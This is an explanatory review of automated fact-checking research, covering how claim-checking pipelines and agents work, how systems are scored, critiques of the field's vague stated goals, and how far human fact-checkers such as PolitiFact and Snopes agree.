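# Automated fact-checking research: unclear goals, inconsistent results and what dependable evidence would take

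## What automated fact-checking is and how its systems work

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. Publishers have long checked their own texts before printing them. Since the early 2000s, independent organisations have also checked statements that politicians, broadcasters and social media users have already made. Automated fact-checking uses software to find checkable statements, gather evidence on them and judge whether they are true. Researchers call such a statement, usually a sentence or two long, a claim. The verdict is the label that a person or system gives the claim, such as true, half true, refuted or not enough information.

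Human fact-checking is a small field and short of money. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University. More than 30 projects stopped in 2025, and 10 started.

Human fact-checkers follow fairly strict rules. The International Fact-Checking Network, in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, requires its signatories to prefer primary sources and to check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They must also present the evidence on both sides in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), a writer at the American site proposes one of six ratings, from True to Pants on Fire, and a panel of at least three editors decides the rating based on the information available when the speaker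 made the claim.

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, drew on ethnographies and interview studies to describe nine stages of professional fact-checking: monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. Software covers only some of these stages. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% of organisations had AI tools in their workflow. About 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and 5.8% expected it to lead.

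### How the research field began

Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, turned the journalists' work into a task for computer scientists. They defined it as the "assignment of a truth value to a claim made in a particular context", which includes the speaker and the date. Because many political claims are neither wholly true nor wholly false, they proposed a five-point ordered scale. They split the work into four stages: extract the statements to check, construct suitable questions, obtain answers from relevant sources, and reach a verdict from the answers. Their intended users were both journalists and ordinary citizens. Many later papers left it unclear who their users would be.

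Their dataset shows how much real fact-checking is hard to handle this way. Of 221 statements that PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had checked, they kept 106. They dropped claims about causes or the future, claims that did not concern facts, and claims whose verdicts rested on data that were not online. They also left out the journalists' written analyses, because the wording revealed the verdicts. Researchers now call this problem leakage, which means that a test includes information that reveals the answer and would be missing in real use.

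A hundred claims are far too few to train a machine-learning system, so Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators create 185,445. The annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one name or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. Separately, annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim, and these became the gold evidence.

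FEVER's labels have a narrower meaning than true and false. Its guidelines discussed the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence describing her as a Colombian singer did not refute the claim, since people can hold two citizenships, so the right label was "not enough information". An ordinary reader might well call the claim false. The labels also reflect only what is in Wikipedia. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, accepted that FEVER's output is not a complete fact-check unless world knowledge is restricted to that encyclopedia.

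FEVER's first baseline system, now only of historical interest, chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but only 31.87% when it also had to find the right evidence. For about 19 claims in every 100, it chose the right label without finding the sentences annotators had marked as evidence. Some of those were lucky guesses. Others may have rested on good evidence that the annotators had missed, because when expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia without a time limit, they found that the ordinary annotators had identified only 72.36% of the relevant sentences. FEVER nevertheless gave the field a shared dataset large enough to train and test systems on, and later datasets such as AVeriTeC returned to real claims and evidence from the web.

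### One claim through the pipeline

On 11 February 2025 Wes Streeting, as Britain's health secretary, told the House of Commons that the government had "inherited a waiting list with a staggering 7.6 million people on it". Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that builds its own software, found the error with help from its tools. According to its article *Wes Streeting overstated the number of people on the NHS waiting list*, the list for planned treatment in England held about 7.6 million cases in July 2024 but only about 6.4 million people, because some patients were waiting for more than one treatment.

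Automated fact-checking systems are usually pipelines, in which each step passes its output to the next. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, by Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, describes the steps as claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification. Working fact-checkers have added a step after claim detection that matches the new claim to old ones.

Spotting claims to check is mostly a problem of volume. The tools of the charity Full Fact process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. The charity's *How we're using AI to scale up global fact checking* describes an early version that sorted sentences by type, such as quantities or cause and effect, which cut hundreds of thousands of candidates to tens of thousands. Software can easily spot a sentence with "7.6 million" in it, but deciding what it should look for is harder. Some researchers want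 claims whose truth the public would care about, while others want any claim that available evidence can settle. Public interest shifts with time and between social groups, and Guo and colleagues cite a finding that journalists trust stories from male sources more and see less need to verify them. A classifier that learns from journalists' past choices may reproduce that habit.

The sentence also has to be made more specific before anyone can check it. It does not give the country, the date or the list, and the best-known NHS waiting list leaves out many people waiting for other services. A checkable version would be "At the end of July 2024, 7.6 million individual people were waiting for planned hospital treatment in England." Kekatos and colleagues found that automated systems largely lack this step. Some tools replace pronouns and other references so that a sentence can stand alone, but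 that does not specify the population, the period or the measure, and the measure is the only thing wrong with this claim.

The next step is to match a new claim to one that has already been checked. By November 2024 Full Fact's tools had caught this same confusion at least 50 times in a year, according to *Minister confuses people and cases on the NHS waiting list* (2024), so a good match saves nearly all the remaining work. The charity explains in *How AI can help fact checkers* that it asks a language model whether two claims mean essentially the same thing, never whether a claim is true. Matching can still go badly wrong if the matcher is too loose. A month before his speech, Streeting had written, correctly, that over 6 million people were waiting for over 7 million episodes of care. That sentence shares its topic, speaker and much of its vocabulary with the false one, so a loose matcher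 would attach the old verdict to it. The figures also change every month, so a verdict on last year's number may not fit this year's. Kekatos and colleagues observe that there is no agreed criterion for when two claims are equivalent.

If no earlier check fits, the system must search a document collection or the web, a step called retrieval. The right source here is NHS England's statistics, but older documents give only the number of cases, because NHS England didn't begin publishing an estimate of the number of people until November 2023, as Full Fact's *Another MP corrects waiting list claim… but others still haven't* notes. Newer pages from reputable sources can also be wrong. In April 2024 a BBC presenter said 620,000 more people were waiting than in late 2022, but Full Fact's *BBC Breakfast gets the increase in people waiting for NHS treatment wrong* (2024) put the true increase at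 around 300,000. NHS England itself announced a fall of about 57,000 patients for August 2024, when the number had risen by about 31,000, according to a Full Fact round-up carried by The Independent. NHS England corrected the release within an hour of hearing from Full Fact.

Ten search results that give the figure "7.6 million people" amount to one piece of evidence if all ten pages repeat the same misreading of one source. Most systems cannot detect this source dependence. Guo and colleagues found that most approaches assume that the collection they draw on is trustworthy, whether it is Wikipedia or whatever a search engine returns.

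The verdict depends heavily on the evidence retrieved. A system should answer "refuted" if it retrieves NHS England's table with both counts. If it retrieves only the case count, it should answer "not enough information", but a system that only compares numbers will answer "supported" because 7.6 million appears in both the claim and the evidence. Thorne and Vlachos describe early systems for numerical claims that worked roughly this way, looking up a stored value and deriving the label from its distance to the claimed one. Streeting's figure is about 19% higher than the count of people but matches the count of cases.

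Human rating scales can make it hard to settle on one verdict. Full Fact's verdict was "This is not correct," but on PolitiFact's six-point scale one could argue for False, or for Mostly False, since the number itself is real. A verdict can be unclear even when the data are clear. Vlachos and Riedel cite a claim by George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, that real household disposable income was rising. It had risen in the latest quarter but fallen over the latest two. It was down if one compared the last four quarters with the four before, but up if one compared 2012 with 2011. A system that retrieved the right table would still have to decide which comparison was fair. Channel 4 rated the claim half true. Jacobson (2026), in *Trump says more Americans are working today than ever*, gave the same rating to a claim about total employment, partly because population growth drives that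 total and economists do not consider it meaningful.

Finally, the verdict needs a written justification. For the waiting list claim, it has to explain that cases outnumber people, and why, and cite the table. Guo and colleagues distinguish two properties that readers easily confuse. A justification is plausible if it convinces readers, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its verdict. A model might label the claim refuted only because past fact-checks about waiting lists tended to end that way, then produce a fluent paragraph about cases and people. That paragraph would be correct but would reveal nothing about how the system will behave on the next claim. When a source revises its figures, as NHS England did, someone also has to revisit every published verdict that used them. Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specified this operation.

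### Fixed pipelines and agents

In a fixed pipeline, the programmer decides the order of the steps. The system searches once, or a set number of times, and gives the highest-ranked passages to a model, which produces a verdict. If the search misses the number of people, the later steps cannot recover it.

Current systems often give a language model more control over the process. Such an agent receives the claim and a search tool, reads the first results, and then chooses whether to search again with other words, open a different source, or stop and give a verdict. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods of this kind, including repeated retrieval, splitting long claims into parts, and using groups of models that work together. With the waiting-list claim, an agent that reads "7.6 million cases" on the first page can spot the mismatch and look for the number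 of people, which is much closer to what a journalist does.

With this freedom, an agent may stop at the first page that agrees with the claim, or count three news reports with the same mistake as confirmation. On the live web it may also find Full Fact's own article and copy the verdict, which is useful to a reader but invalidates a test of reasoning. Errors are also harder to diagnose in an agent than in a pipeline. Thorne and colleagues identified the selection of evidence sentences as the hardest part of their pipeline by replacing individual components with the gold annotations and measuring how much the result improved. An agent mixes searching with judging, so a final score gives little clue to where a failure began unless researchers record and examine each query.

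### Tasks that share a name

Misinformation researchers use terms loosely. Thorne and Vlachos found three names for the task of judging whether an article's body supports its headline: fake news detection, stance classification and incongruent headline detection. At least three other lines of work are easy to mistake for checking a claim against evidence.

One approach classifies articles as fake news, often by their style. The input is typically a whole article, and the labels may cover matters other than truth, such as satire. Loaded language can reveal a hoax site, but Guo and colleagues warn that surface patterns fail on well-presented misinformation, including machine-generated text. Streeting's false sentence in February and his true one in January are both ordinary ministerial prose, so a style classifier could not tell them apart on the basis of their truth.

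In rumour detection research, a rumour is an unverified statement in circulation, typically on social media. Systems look for rumours in a stream of posts with the help of replies, likes and reposts. A related task uses the same signals to predict whether a rumour is true. This can help in the first hours of an event, when no document exists to check against. But these signals measure how people share and respond to a statement, and an error that ministers and broadcasters repeat in good faith may not spread like a rumour.

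The newest of these related tasks is checking a language model's own output for hallucinations, which are plausible statements that the model has made up. Often the test is whether the output agrees with documents that the user supplied. A summary that copies "7.6 million people" from a mistaken news report passes that test but is still false. Using a language model to verify outside claims is a different task, although it shares techniques with this one. Rahman and colleagues present their review as a study of how researchers evaluate text from language models, yet their selection criteria admitted studies that use the models to verify outside claims.

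### How researchers score systems

Researchers score a system by comparing its verdicts with the reference labels, which are the verdicts a dataset records as correct. Accuracy is the share of claims on which the two match. Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. For the label "refuted", precision is the share of the system's "refuted" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of claims with the reference label "refuted" that the system also labels "refuted". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

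The made-up results below are for 100 claims, most of them true. Each row shows the system's verdicts for claims with a given reference label.

| Reference label | Answered supported | Answered refuted | Answered not enough information | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (85) | 83 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Refuted (10) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Not enough information (5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

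The system is right on 85 claims, an accuracy of 85%. Its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because it misses eight of the ten false claims and never recognises a lack of evidence. A program that always answered "supported" would also reach 85% accuracy, with a macro-F1 of 0.31. Rahman and colleagues caution that the standard classification metrics can mislead when labels are this uneven. In FEVER, 55% of the training claims were supported, but the test set was split equally among the three labels, so the always-supported program would be 55% accurate on the training claims and 33% accurate on the test set. A few rare cases can also change macro-F1 sharply. One more correct answer among the five claims in the bottom row would raise it from 0.41 to 0.51.

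All these scores depend on the reference labels being correct. To test the labels, researchers give the same claims to several annotators and compute kappa, which corrects agreement for chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected from random labelling at the same rates. Suppose two annotators each call 90 of 100 claims supported and 10 refuted, and agree on 86. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22.

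For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two annotators. If the labels in that sample were distributed roughly as in the training data, two annotators agreed on about 81% of the claims on average. The claims were short sentences about single facts, and annotators could use only Wikipedia as a source.

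## What reviews of the literature found about the field's goals

Thorne and Vlachos's 2018 survey of automated fact-checking covered work from natural language processing, machine learning, knowledge representation, databases and journalism. Researchers in these fields often did not know of each other's papers, and their inconsistent terms made it hard to build on earlier results. The survey proposed common definitions and highlighted how methods differ in their use of evidence, a distinction that applies across all the other categories.

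The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem within one step of the pipeline, claim detection. Several isolated lines of research had studied versions of this step, and the author had to ask whether those versions were all variants of one task.

A common vocabulary makes papers easier to find and compare, but it does not settle who is supposed to use the systems, or for what.

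### A hundred papers and their intended uses

Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, examined the 100 most-cited papers from an online list accompanying the survey by Guo and colleagues. The papers date from 2008 to 2021, with 77 from 2018 or later. Two of the three researchers read each paper's introduction, and the abstract if the introduction lacked something important, and copied out the passages on what the paper did and why.

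The annotators then labelled six things: whose statements the system would check, who would act on its output, who would own it, which machine-learning method it used, how people would apply it, and what it was meant to achieve. In a complete account, for example, journalists might use a media company's classifier to decide which claims by politicians to check first, in order to limit misinformation. The annotators added categories as needed in a first round, then relabelled every paper with the final list. Their agreement on the accounts of use was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

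The reviewers found that 56% of the papers described their goals vaguely. The most common kind of vagueness, in 31% of papers, was vague identification, where papers proposed to detect likely misinformation but didn't say what should be done with it. A platform could delete a flagged post, attach a warning to it or send it to a journalist, and these options have very different consequences.

Another 19% had what the study calls vague opposition, where the authors presented their work as a response to misinformation without mentioning any way of using it. One example is the FEVER paper, whose introduction goes from the growing demand for verification to the new dataset. Vlachos co-wrote both the study and the FEVER paper, so he was criticising his own work too. The third category, vague debunking, made up 14%. In these papers, the authors wanted to produce evidence-based refutations but did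 not say whether the system would replace fact-checkers or help them. The three shares add up to more than 56% because some papers fell into more than one category.

Papers could also contain clear accounts, sometimes alongside vague ones:

| Clearly stated use | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Do the whole job of professional fact-checkers | 22% |
| Help journalists check public claims | 18% |
| Help readers judge what they read | 8% |
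| Learn about language or misinformation, with no practical use intended | 8% |
| Help people maintain reference works and databases, such as Wikipedia | 7% |
| Help journalists check their own articles before publication | 4% |
| Moderate social media automatically | 4% |
| Detect lies for the police or courts | 1% |

None of the papers proposed to help human moderators on social media.

Limiting misinformation was the aim in 82 of the 100 papers. The study also gives this share as 78.1%, but that must be a percentage of some smaller, more numerous unit, because the same list includes values as low as 0.4%, which are impossible with 100 papers.

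The clear accounts also had problems. Of the papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included evidence retrieval, although most of a fact-checker's work is finding and explaining evidence. A program that only printed "refuted" would have replaced very little of Full Fact's article on the NHS waiting list. Half of the accounts of automated moderation involved deleting posts by algorithm, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research in which removing posts increased the spread of the same message on other platforms.

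Few authors offered evidence that their plan would work. In 18% of the clear accounts, they cited earlier research to support it. The figure for vague accounts is 0%, but only because the coding rules treat an account too vague to test as unsupported. Even the 18% comes from a lenient count, since a citation counted whether or not the cited work supported the claim. For example, one paper was cited as evidence that full automation is effective, though it had only suggested that the task might be relevant. Accounts of pure research also nearly always counted as supported, so the share is probably lower among papers with a practical aim.

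### The view from journalism research

*Automated Fact-Checking to Support Professional Practices* (Dierickx, Lindén and Opdahl, 2023), a larger review from the same year, reached a similar result by another method. Dierickx and colleagues searched three databases in March 2022 and kept 267 of 918 results, all from 2017 or later. About 81% of the articles came from computer science, and less than 7% from social science or journalism studies. End users featured in about 20% of the articles and journalism in about 15%. Only 21 articles dealt with both, and just one of those explored fact-checkers' needs through the tools they use.

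Dierickx and colleagues read the abstracts, and the full text when in doubt. They defined an end user as a fact-checker employed by a fact-checking organisation or a newsroom, which excludes Wikipedia editors, moderators and ordinary readers. Both choices probably lower the 20% figure. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who read introductions and accepted any kind of user, found that even among the clear accounts, only 51% named someone to act on the output. Among the vague accounts, the share was about 7% for identification and for opposition, and zero for debunking.

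The journalism review also shows that results are hard to compare across the field. One dataset labels claims true, false or half-true, another has a label for unproven claims, and a third uses contradiction, compatible and unrelated. Ninety-two articles reported F1 scores, which ranged from 5% to 99.6%. These scores are almost useless for judging which systems are better, because the tasks, labels and data all differed.

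### Why vague goals might do harm

Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that vagueness keeps the field from reaching its own goals, first because it leads to overclaiming. Researchers who have not worked out how a classifier would limit misinformation cannot judge whether it could, yet they promise in their introductions that it will. If they are wrong, their paper adds to public confusion about misinformation.

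Vague goals are also harder to criticize. Schlichtkrull and colleagues could compare some authors' proposals to delete false posts with studies of deletion, but they had no plan to examine when a paper stopped at identifying misinformation. Authors who have no particular user in mind also have nobody to ask for advice. This matters most for systems that write justifications, because people with different technical knowledge take different things from the same explanation. Only 6.25% of the accounts that involved writing justifications mentioned who would act on them, and in every case it was professional journalists.

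Researchers still need to think about users when a system shows its evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe three ways even credible evidence can mislead. People may accept a document as important because the system ranked it first. They may be impressed by the number of documents when all of them go back to one source. Or they may interpret the evidence through their prejudices. How likely each error is depends partly on the reader. For example, an experienced fact-checker might notice repeated sources that a hurried social media user would miss.

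The claim that vagueness leads to worse tools is plausible but untested. The study measured how often authors were vague, but it did not compare vague and clear papers to see which led to better tools or fewer exaggerated claims. Some of its worst examples, such as the plan to replace fact-checkers with a classifier, come from clear papers, so naming a use clearly does not prevent a bad match between method and goal. It does make the mismatch easy to spot, which is a good reason to believe the point about criticism.

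Schlichtkrull and colleagues could only guess at the causes, because finding out would require interviewing the papers' authors. Many datasets contain invented claims, which makes it hard to promise anything about real misinformation. Competing on a leaderboard is easier than testing a system with people. Some researchers may think it obvious that detecting misinformation helps to fight it, and others may find the literature in psychology and journalism daunting.

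The study ends with five recommendations:

1. Authors should name the people who will act on the output. A model in the hands of a journalist and the same model in the hands of a moderator need separate evaluations.
2. They should explain how those people will use it. This would deal with vague opposition, where any mention of use is missing.
3. They should consider users other than professional journalists, who made up 62% of the people meant to act on the output. Citizen journalists, whom Vlachos and Riedel had in mind in 2014, had almost disappeared from the later papers.
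4. The method, the use and the goal should fit together, and existing research should support the connection. Studies of human fact-checking suggest, for instance, that a correction should explain how the false claim came about, which a bare label cannot do.
5. Where no such research exists, authors should ask the intended users what they need or test the system with them. As a model, the study cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues from 2020, in which crowdworkers judged claims more accurately after they had received evidence briefs from a system.

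Most authors could follow the first two recommendations in a paragraph. The fifth is the only one that would show whether a system limits misinformation, but it may require an experiment with human participants, which takes skills and money that many language-processing groups do not have.

### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that basic research needs no user. A scientist may want to know whether a model can reason from a table to a verdict, whatever anyone later does with the answer. The study's categories allow for this by including scientific curiosity as a clear goal. A follow-up study, *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), classes theoretical work as vague only if the paper leaves that purpose unstated or adds a social goal without explaining the connection. Many of the 82 papers with the stated aim of limiting misinformation may have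 been basic research with a conventional opening paragraph, in which case removing that aim could have answered the criticism.

People also use tools in ways their makers never planned. Filtering the output of other language systems was a rare aim in the 2023 sample, at 3.0% of the items coded. By 2025 Rahman and colleagues were reviewing ways to check what language models write against outside evidence, a task closely related to the one FEVER had set for human-written claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues accept that a study of stated intentions misses such cases. A later use still needs its own test, because a good score on short claims about Wikipedia does not show that the same method will catch errors in a chatbot's medical advice.

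In 2021 an outside reader spent a few days with the literature and came away with a low opinion of it. Existing systems mostly collected claims worth checking and fetched a first set of pages, while work on weighing evidence had barely begun. The reader expected the first somewhat useful system between 2023 and 2026, and thought this would depend partly on specialised investment.

The forecast held up if "somewhat useful" includes help with parts of the job. Besides catching repeated errors such as the one about the waiting list, Full Fact's software can transcribe audio and video and flag possibly false claims in speeches and livestreams, according to IJNet's *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists*. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports that fact-checking organisations increasingly use generative AI in verification work. *Mapping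 AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) found that organisations valued AI for repetitive tasks such as transcription, translation and monitoring. In these uses, people still decide the verdict. The reader of 2021 had not said who should find the system useful or for which task, so a stricter judge could score the forecast differently.

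This success is weak evidence against Schlichtkrull and colleagues' argument for naming users. Full Fact builds tools that its own staff use, and seven organisations (36.8%) in the survey by Cuartielles had developed their own. People who build tools for colleagues know who the users are, even if they never write a paper about it. Nobody has systematically compared such tools with ones built from the research literature, but these examples fit the argument at least as well as they fit the objection.

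The annotators read only abstracts and introductions, relying on earlier findings that authors mostly discuss intended use in their introductions, but a paper may discuss its users in a later section. They also ignored anything the authors merely implied, although a reader of a paper on claim detection can often guess that it is for fact-checkers. The 56% figure is therefore best read as the share of papers with a vague account at the start, and fewer were probably vague throughout. The selection also favoured older papers, which have had more time to collect citations, and all of them appeared before language models changed how researchers build these systems.

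### Whether later papers are clearer

The follow-up by Chamoun and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2023 study, covered 102 papers from January 2023 to December 2024. This time a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did the labelling. It first identified the users, methods and goals in each paragraph. Logical rules then estimated which account of use these elements suggested, and the model made the final choice using the rules' output and the context.

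By Chamoun and colleagues' count, the share of papers aimed at full automation fell from 22.0% to 7.8%, while the share aimed at helping human fact-checkers rose from 18.0% to 27.5%. The share proposing to generate justifications rose from 9.0% to 21.6%. They also reported more pure research, largely because many papers now test what language models can do. Vague opposition had declined and vague debunking had increased, and they concluded that vagueness had risen overall.

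That last conclusion is shaky. Chamoun and colleagues had tested their method on papers from the 2023 study, where they could compare its labels with the human ones:

| Account of use | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|
| Help with checking public claims | 0.57 |
| Full automation | 0.51 |
| Vague identification | 0.45 |
| Vague debunking | 0.32 |
| Scientific curiosity | 0.20 |
| Vague opposition | 0.04 |

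The method almost never labels vague opposition correctly (its F1 is 0.04), so the apparent decline in that category may come entirely from the change of annotator. Chamoun and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes falls back on vague debunking, the category that grew. For all vague accounts together, precision was 0.76 and F1 was 0.59, which implies a recall of about 0.48, so the method missed roughly half of the vague accounts that humans had found.

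People labelled the first sample and a machine labelled the second, so a difference between the samples may reflect the labelling as much as the papers. A fairer comparison would use the machine's labels for both, or have people label the newer papers. The fall in full automation as a goal is easier to believe because it is large and the machine labels that category somewhat better. It also agrees with Kekatos and colleagues, who describe the computational literature as aiming to assist people. But no one has yet reliably measured whether authors now state their goals more clearly than they did before 2022.

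### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews share much of the field's technical focus. Rahman and colleagues narrowed 14,685 database records to 64 articles and asked five questions about them, on metrics, hallucinations, datasets, prompting and fine-tuning, and retrieval. None of the questions was about who would use the systems. Kekatos and colleagues observed that five influential earlier surveys all followed the stages of the pipeline. With that structure, it is easy to assess how well a retrieval method works without asking who it is for. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (2025), a survey of misinformation detection, compared how earlier surveys treated human psychology and found that one from 2022 ignored it altogether.

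Kekatos and colleagues also found that researchers have built many systems that write justifications without stating what makes a justification correct. Naming a user would not solve this, because a team could decide to write for journalists, interview them and build a good interface, and still have no agreed standard to test the text against. Kekatos and colleagues propose that the evidence should logically entail the justification, which they acknowledge goes further than the fact-checkers' own code requires.

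*Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a position paper on checking medical claims, involved medical experts in a study that compared each claim with ten retrieved research abstracts. Many claims were too underspecified for a system to settle from start to finish. An invented example is "magnesium helps you sleep", which doesn't specify the dose, the kind of person or what counts as better sleep. The paper recommends a system that talks with the user to clarify the claim, and accepts that this would be slower and harder to scale. The study covered only a small number of claims, but a short exchange seems more useful to a patient than a verdict on a sentence that could mean several things.

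Complaints about the field's priorities have continued. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study, found "critical rifts" between the tools and what fact-checkers need. *Overview of ROMCIR 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop about misinformation and search, summarises a keynote in which the language researcher Tommaso Caselli argued that the field puts small technical improvements ahead of the needs of journalists, fact-checkers and the public, and should measure success "on outcomes rather than benchmarks". This is one experienced researcher's judgement rather than a count, but it closely matches what Schlichtkrull and colleagues found in the older papers.

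A 2026 research competition shows both progress and old habits. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) justifies its interest in choosing claims to check by noting that experts have repeatedly called this important to them. The lab also added a task in which systems write a complete fact-checking article, which is much closer than a label to what fact-checkers publish. One of the entries, *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), opens with the familiar argument that the field needs automation because misinformation spreads faster than professionals can check it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a category for this reasoning, in which authors assume that automating a human task will be effective.

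The argument for this task leaves out an important step. Each system receives the claim, the verdict and a set of source documents, so it starts after most of the checking is done. It would help an overstretched newsroom only if writing up results takes a large share of the time and editors can correct a machine's draft faster than they can write their own. The organisers score the articles on whether they entail the professional's version, cite the sources accurately and fully, and cover all the evidence supplied. None of these scores measures whether a system would save a fact-checker any time.

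## How far human fact-checkers agree

Researchers often use verdicts from published fact-checks as the reference labels for real claims. If two experienced organisations give the same claim different verdicts, a system that matches one verdict is wrong according to the other.

### Comparing published verdicts

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected the articles that PolitiFact and Snopes, an American site best known for checking rumours, had published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software compared Snopes's 11,639 claims with PolitiFact's 10,710 and found a match for 749 of them. In 521 of these pairs (69.6%), the two sites had given the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

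| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer ratings, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Scam" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked at a different time and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The sites contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction was about the politician Ben Carson, who had written in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

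The other differences are milder. On 9 April 2021 Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False in an article that cited Snopes. Both sites agreed that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated that claim False, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False because a spending bill had increased the budgets of lawmakers' offices.

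Finding only one contradiction in 749 pairs is reassuring for readers, who can compare the explanations, but less so for anyone who trains a classifier on the ratings alone. Without the 57 mismatched pairs, 171 of the remaining 692 (25%) still have different labels, so a program that reproduced every Snopes rating would match PolitiFact on only about 75% of these claims. When Lee and colleagues combined True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, agreement across all 749 pairs rose only to 74.2%.

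The matching was also rough. The software measured how many words two claims shared, with more weight on rare words, and accepted any pair above a fixed threshold. On a set of claims that people had matched by hand, its precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.69. If the precision was the same here, about 187 of the 749 pairs were false matches. The researchers found 57, but they read only the pairs with different ratings, so roughly 130 more may be among the 521 pairs with the same rating. This is quite possible because most verdicts at both sites are some form of false, so two unrelated claims will often receive the same rating. Without those pairs, exact agreement would be about 70% instead of 75%.

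### Why other studies found less agreement

The hand-matched claims came from Chloe Lim's comparison of PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The Post rates false and misleading statements from one Pinocchio, for shading the facts, to four, for "whoppers". In a preliminary version of her study, on candidates in the 2016 American election, Lim reported that the two fact-checkers had given completely opposite ratings to 14 of the 70 statements they had both checked. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true.

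Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, checked the underlying table and found no statement that one outlet had rated true and the other false. Lim had converted both sets of ratings to five-point scales and then split each scale in two, with Half True and Two Pinocchios on the true side. In four cases PolitiFact had chosen Mostly False and the Post had chosen Two Pinocchios, which are neighbouring ratings but fell on different sides of the split. Three more cases paired Half True with Three Pinocchios. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, said Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False. According to Lee and colleagues, Lim's published 2018 paper found that the two outlets agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in the ambiguous range.

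Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, used different data and also found weak agreement in the middle of the rating scale. They compared PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements during his first presidency with the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading ones. For the 109 statements that both outlets had graded, the ratings of how false they were had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Agreement was nearly perfect for statements that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire, but the number of Pinocchios looked almost random for those it had rated Half True. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's statement "I've won awards on environmental protection", while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State.

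The Post's database contained no statements that the Post considered true. Correlations tend to shrink when the data cover only part of a scale, so 0.45 may understate the agreement. But the near-complete agreement on true versus false, which Markowitz and colleagues emphasise, is partly a result of how the statements were selected, because both outlets had already found some fault with every statement in the main comparison. A better test used the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, only one of which appeared in the Post's database. In a separate sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered eight of the statements and FactCheck.org 21, with no conflict over whether any was true. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the Snopes comparison.

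Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, had earlier found high consistency in fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns. She counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict because, she told Poynter, the rating scales of PolitiFact and the Post did not correspond well. This is a sensible way to compare conclusions, but it hides any disagreement about how inaccurate a claim was.

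The way researchers merge the scales can therefore decide the result. Suppose PolitiFact rates a statement Half True and another outlet gives it the equivalent of Mostly False:

| How researchers compare the ratings | Result for this statement |
|---|---|
| Require the same original rating, as Lee and colleagues first did | Disagreement |
| Cut the scale in two below Half True, as Lim's preliminary study did | Opposite verdicts |
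| Count every degree of inaccuracy as inaccurate, as Amazeen did | Agreement |
| Correlate the degrees of falsity, as Markowitz and colleagues did | A difference of one step |

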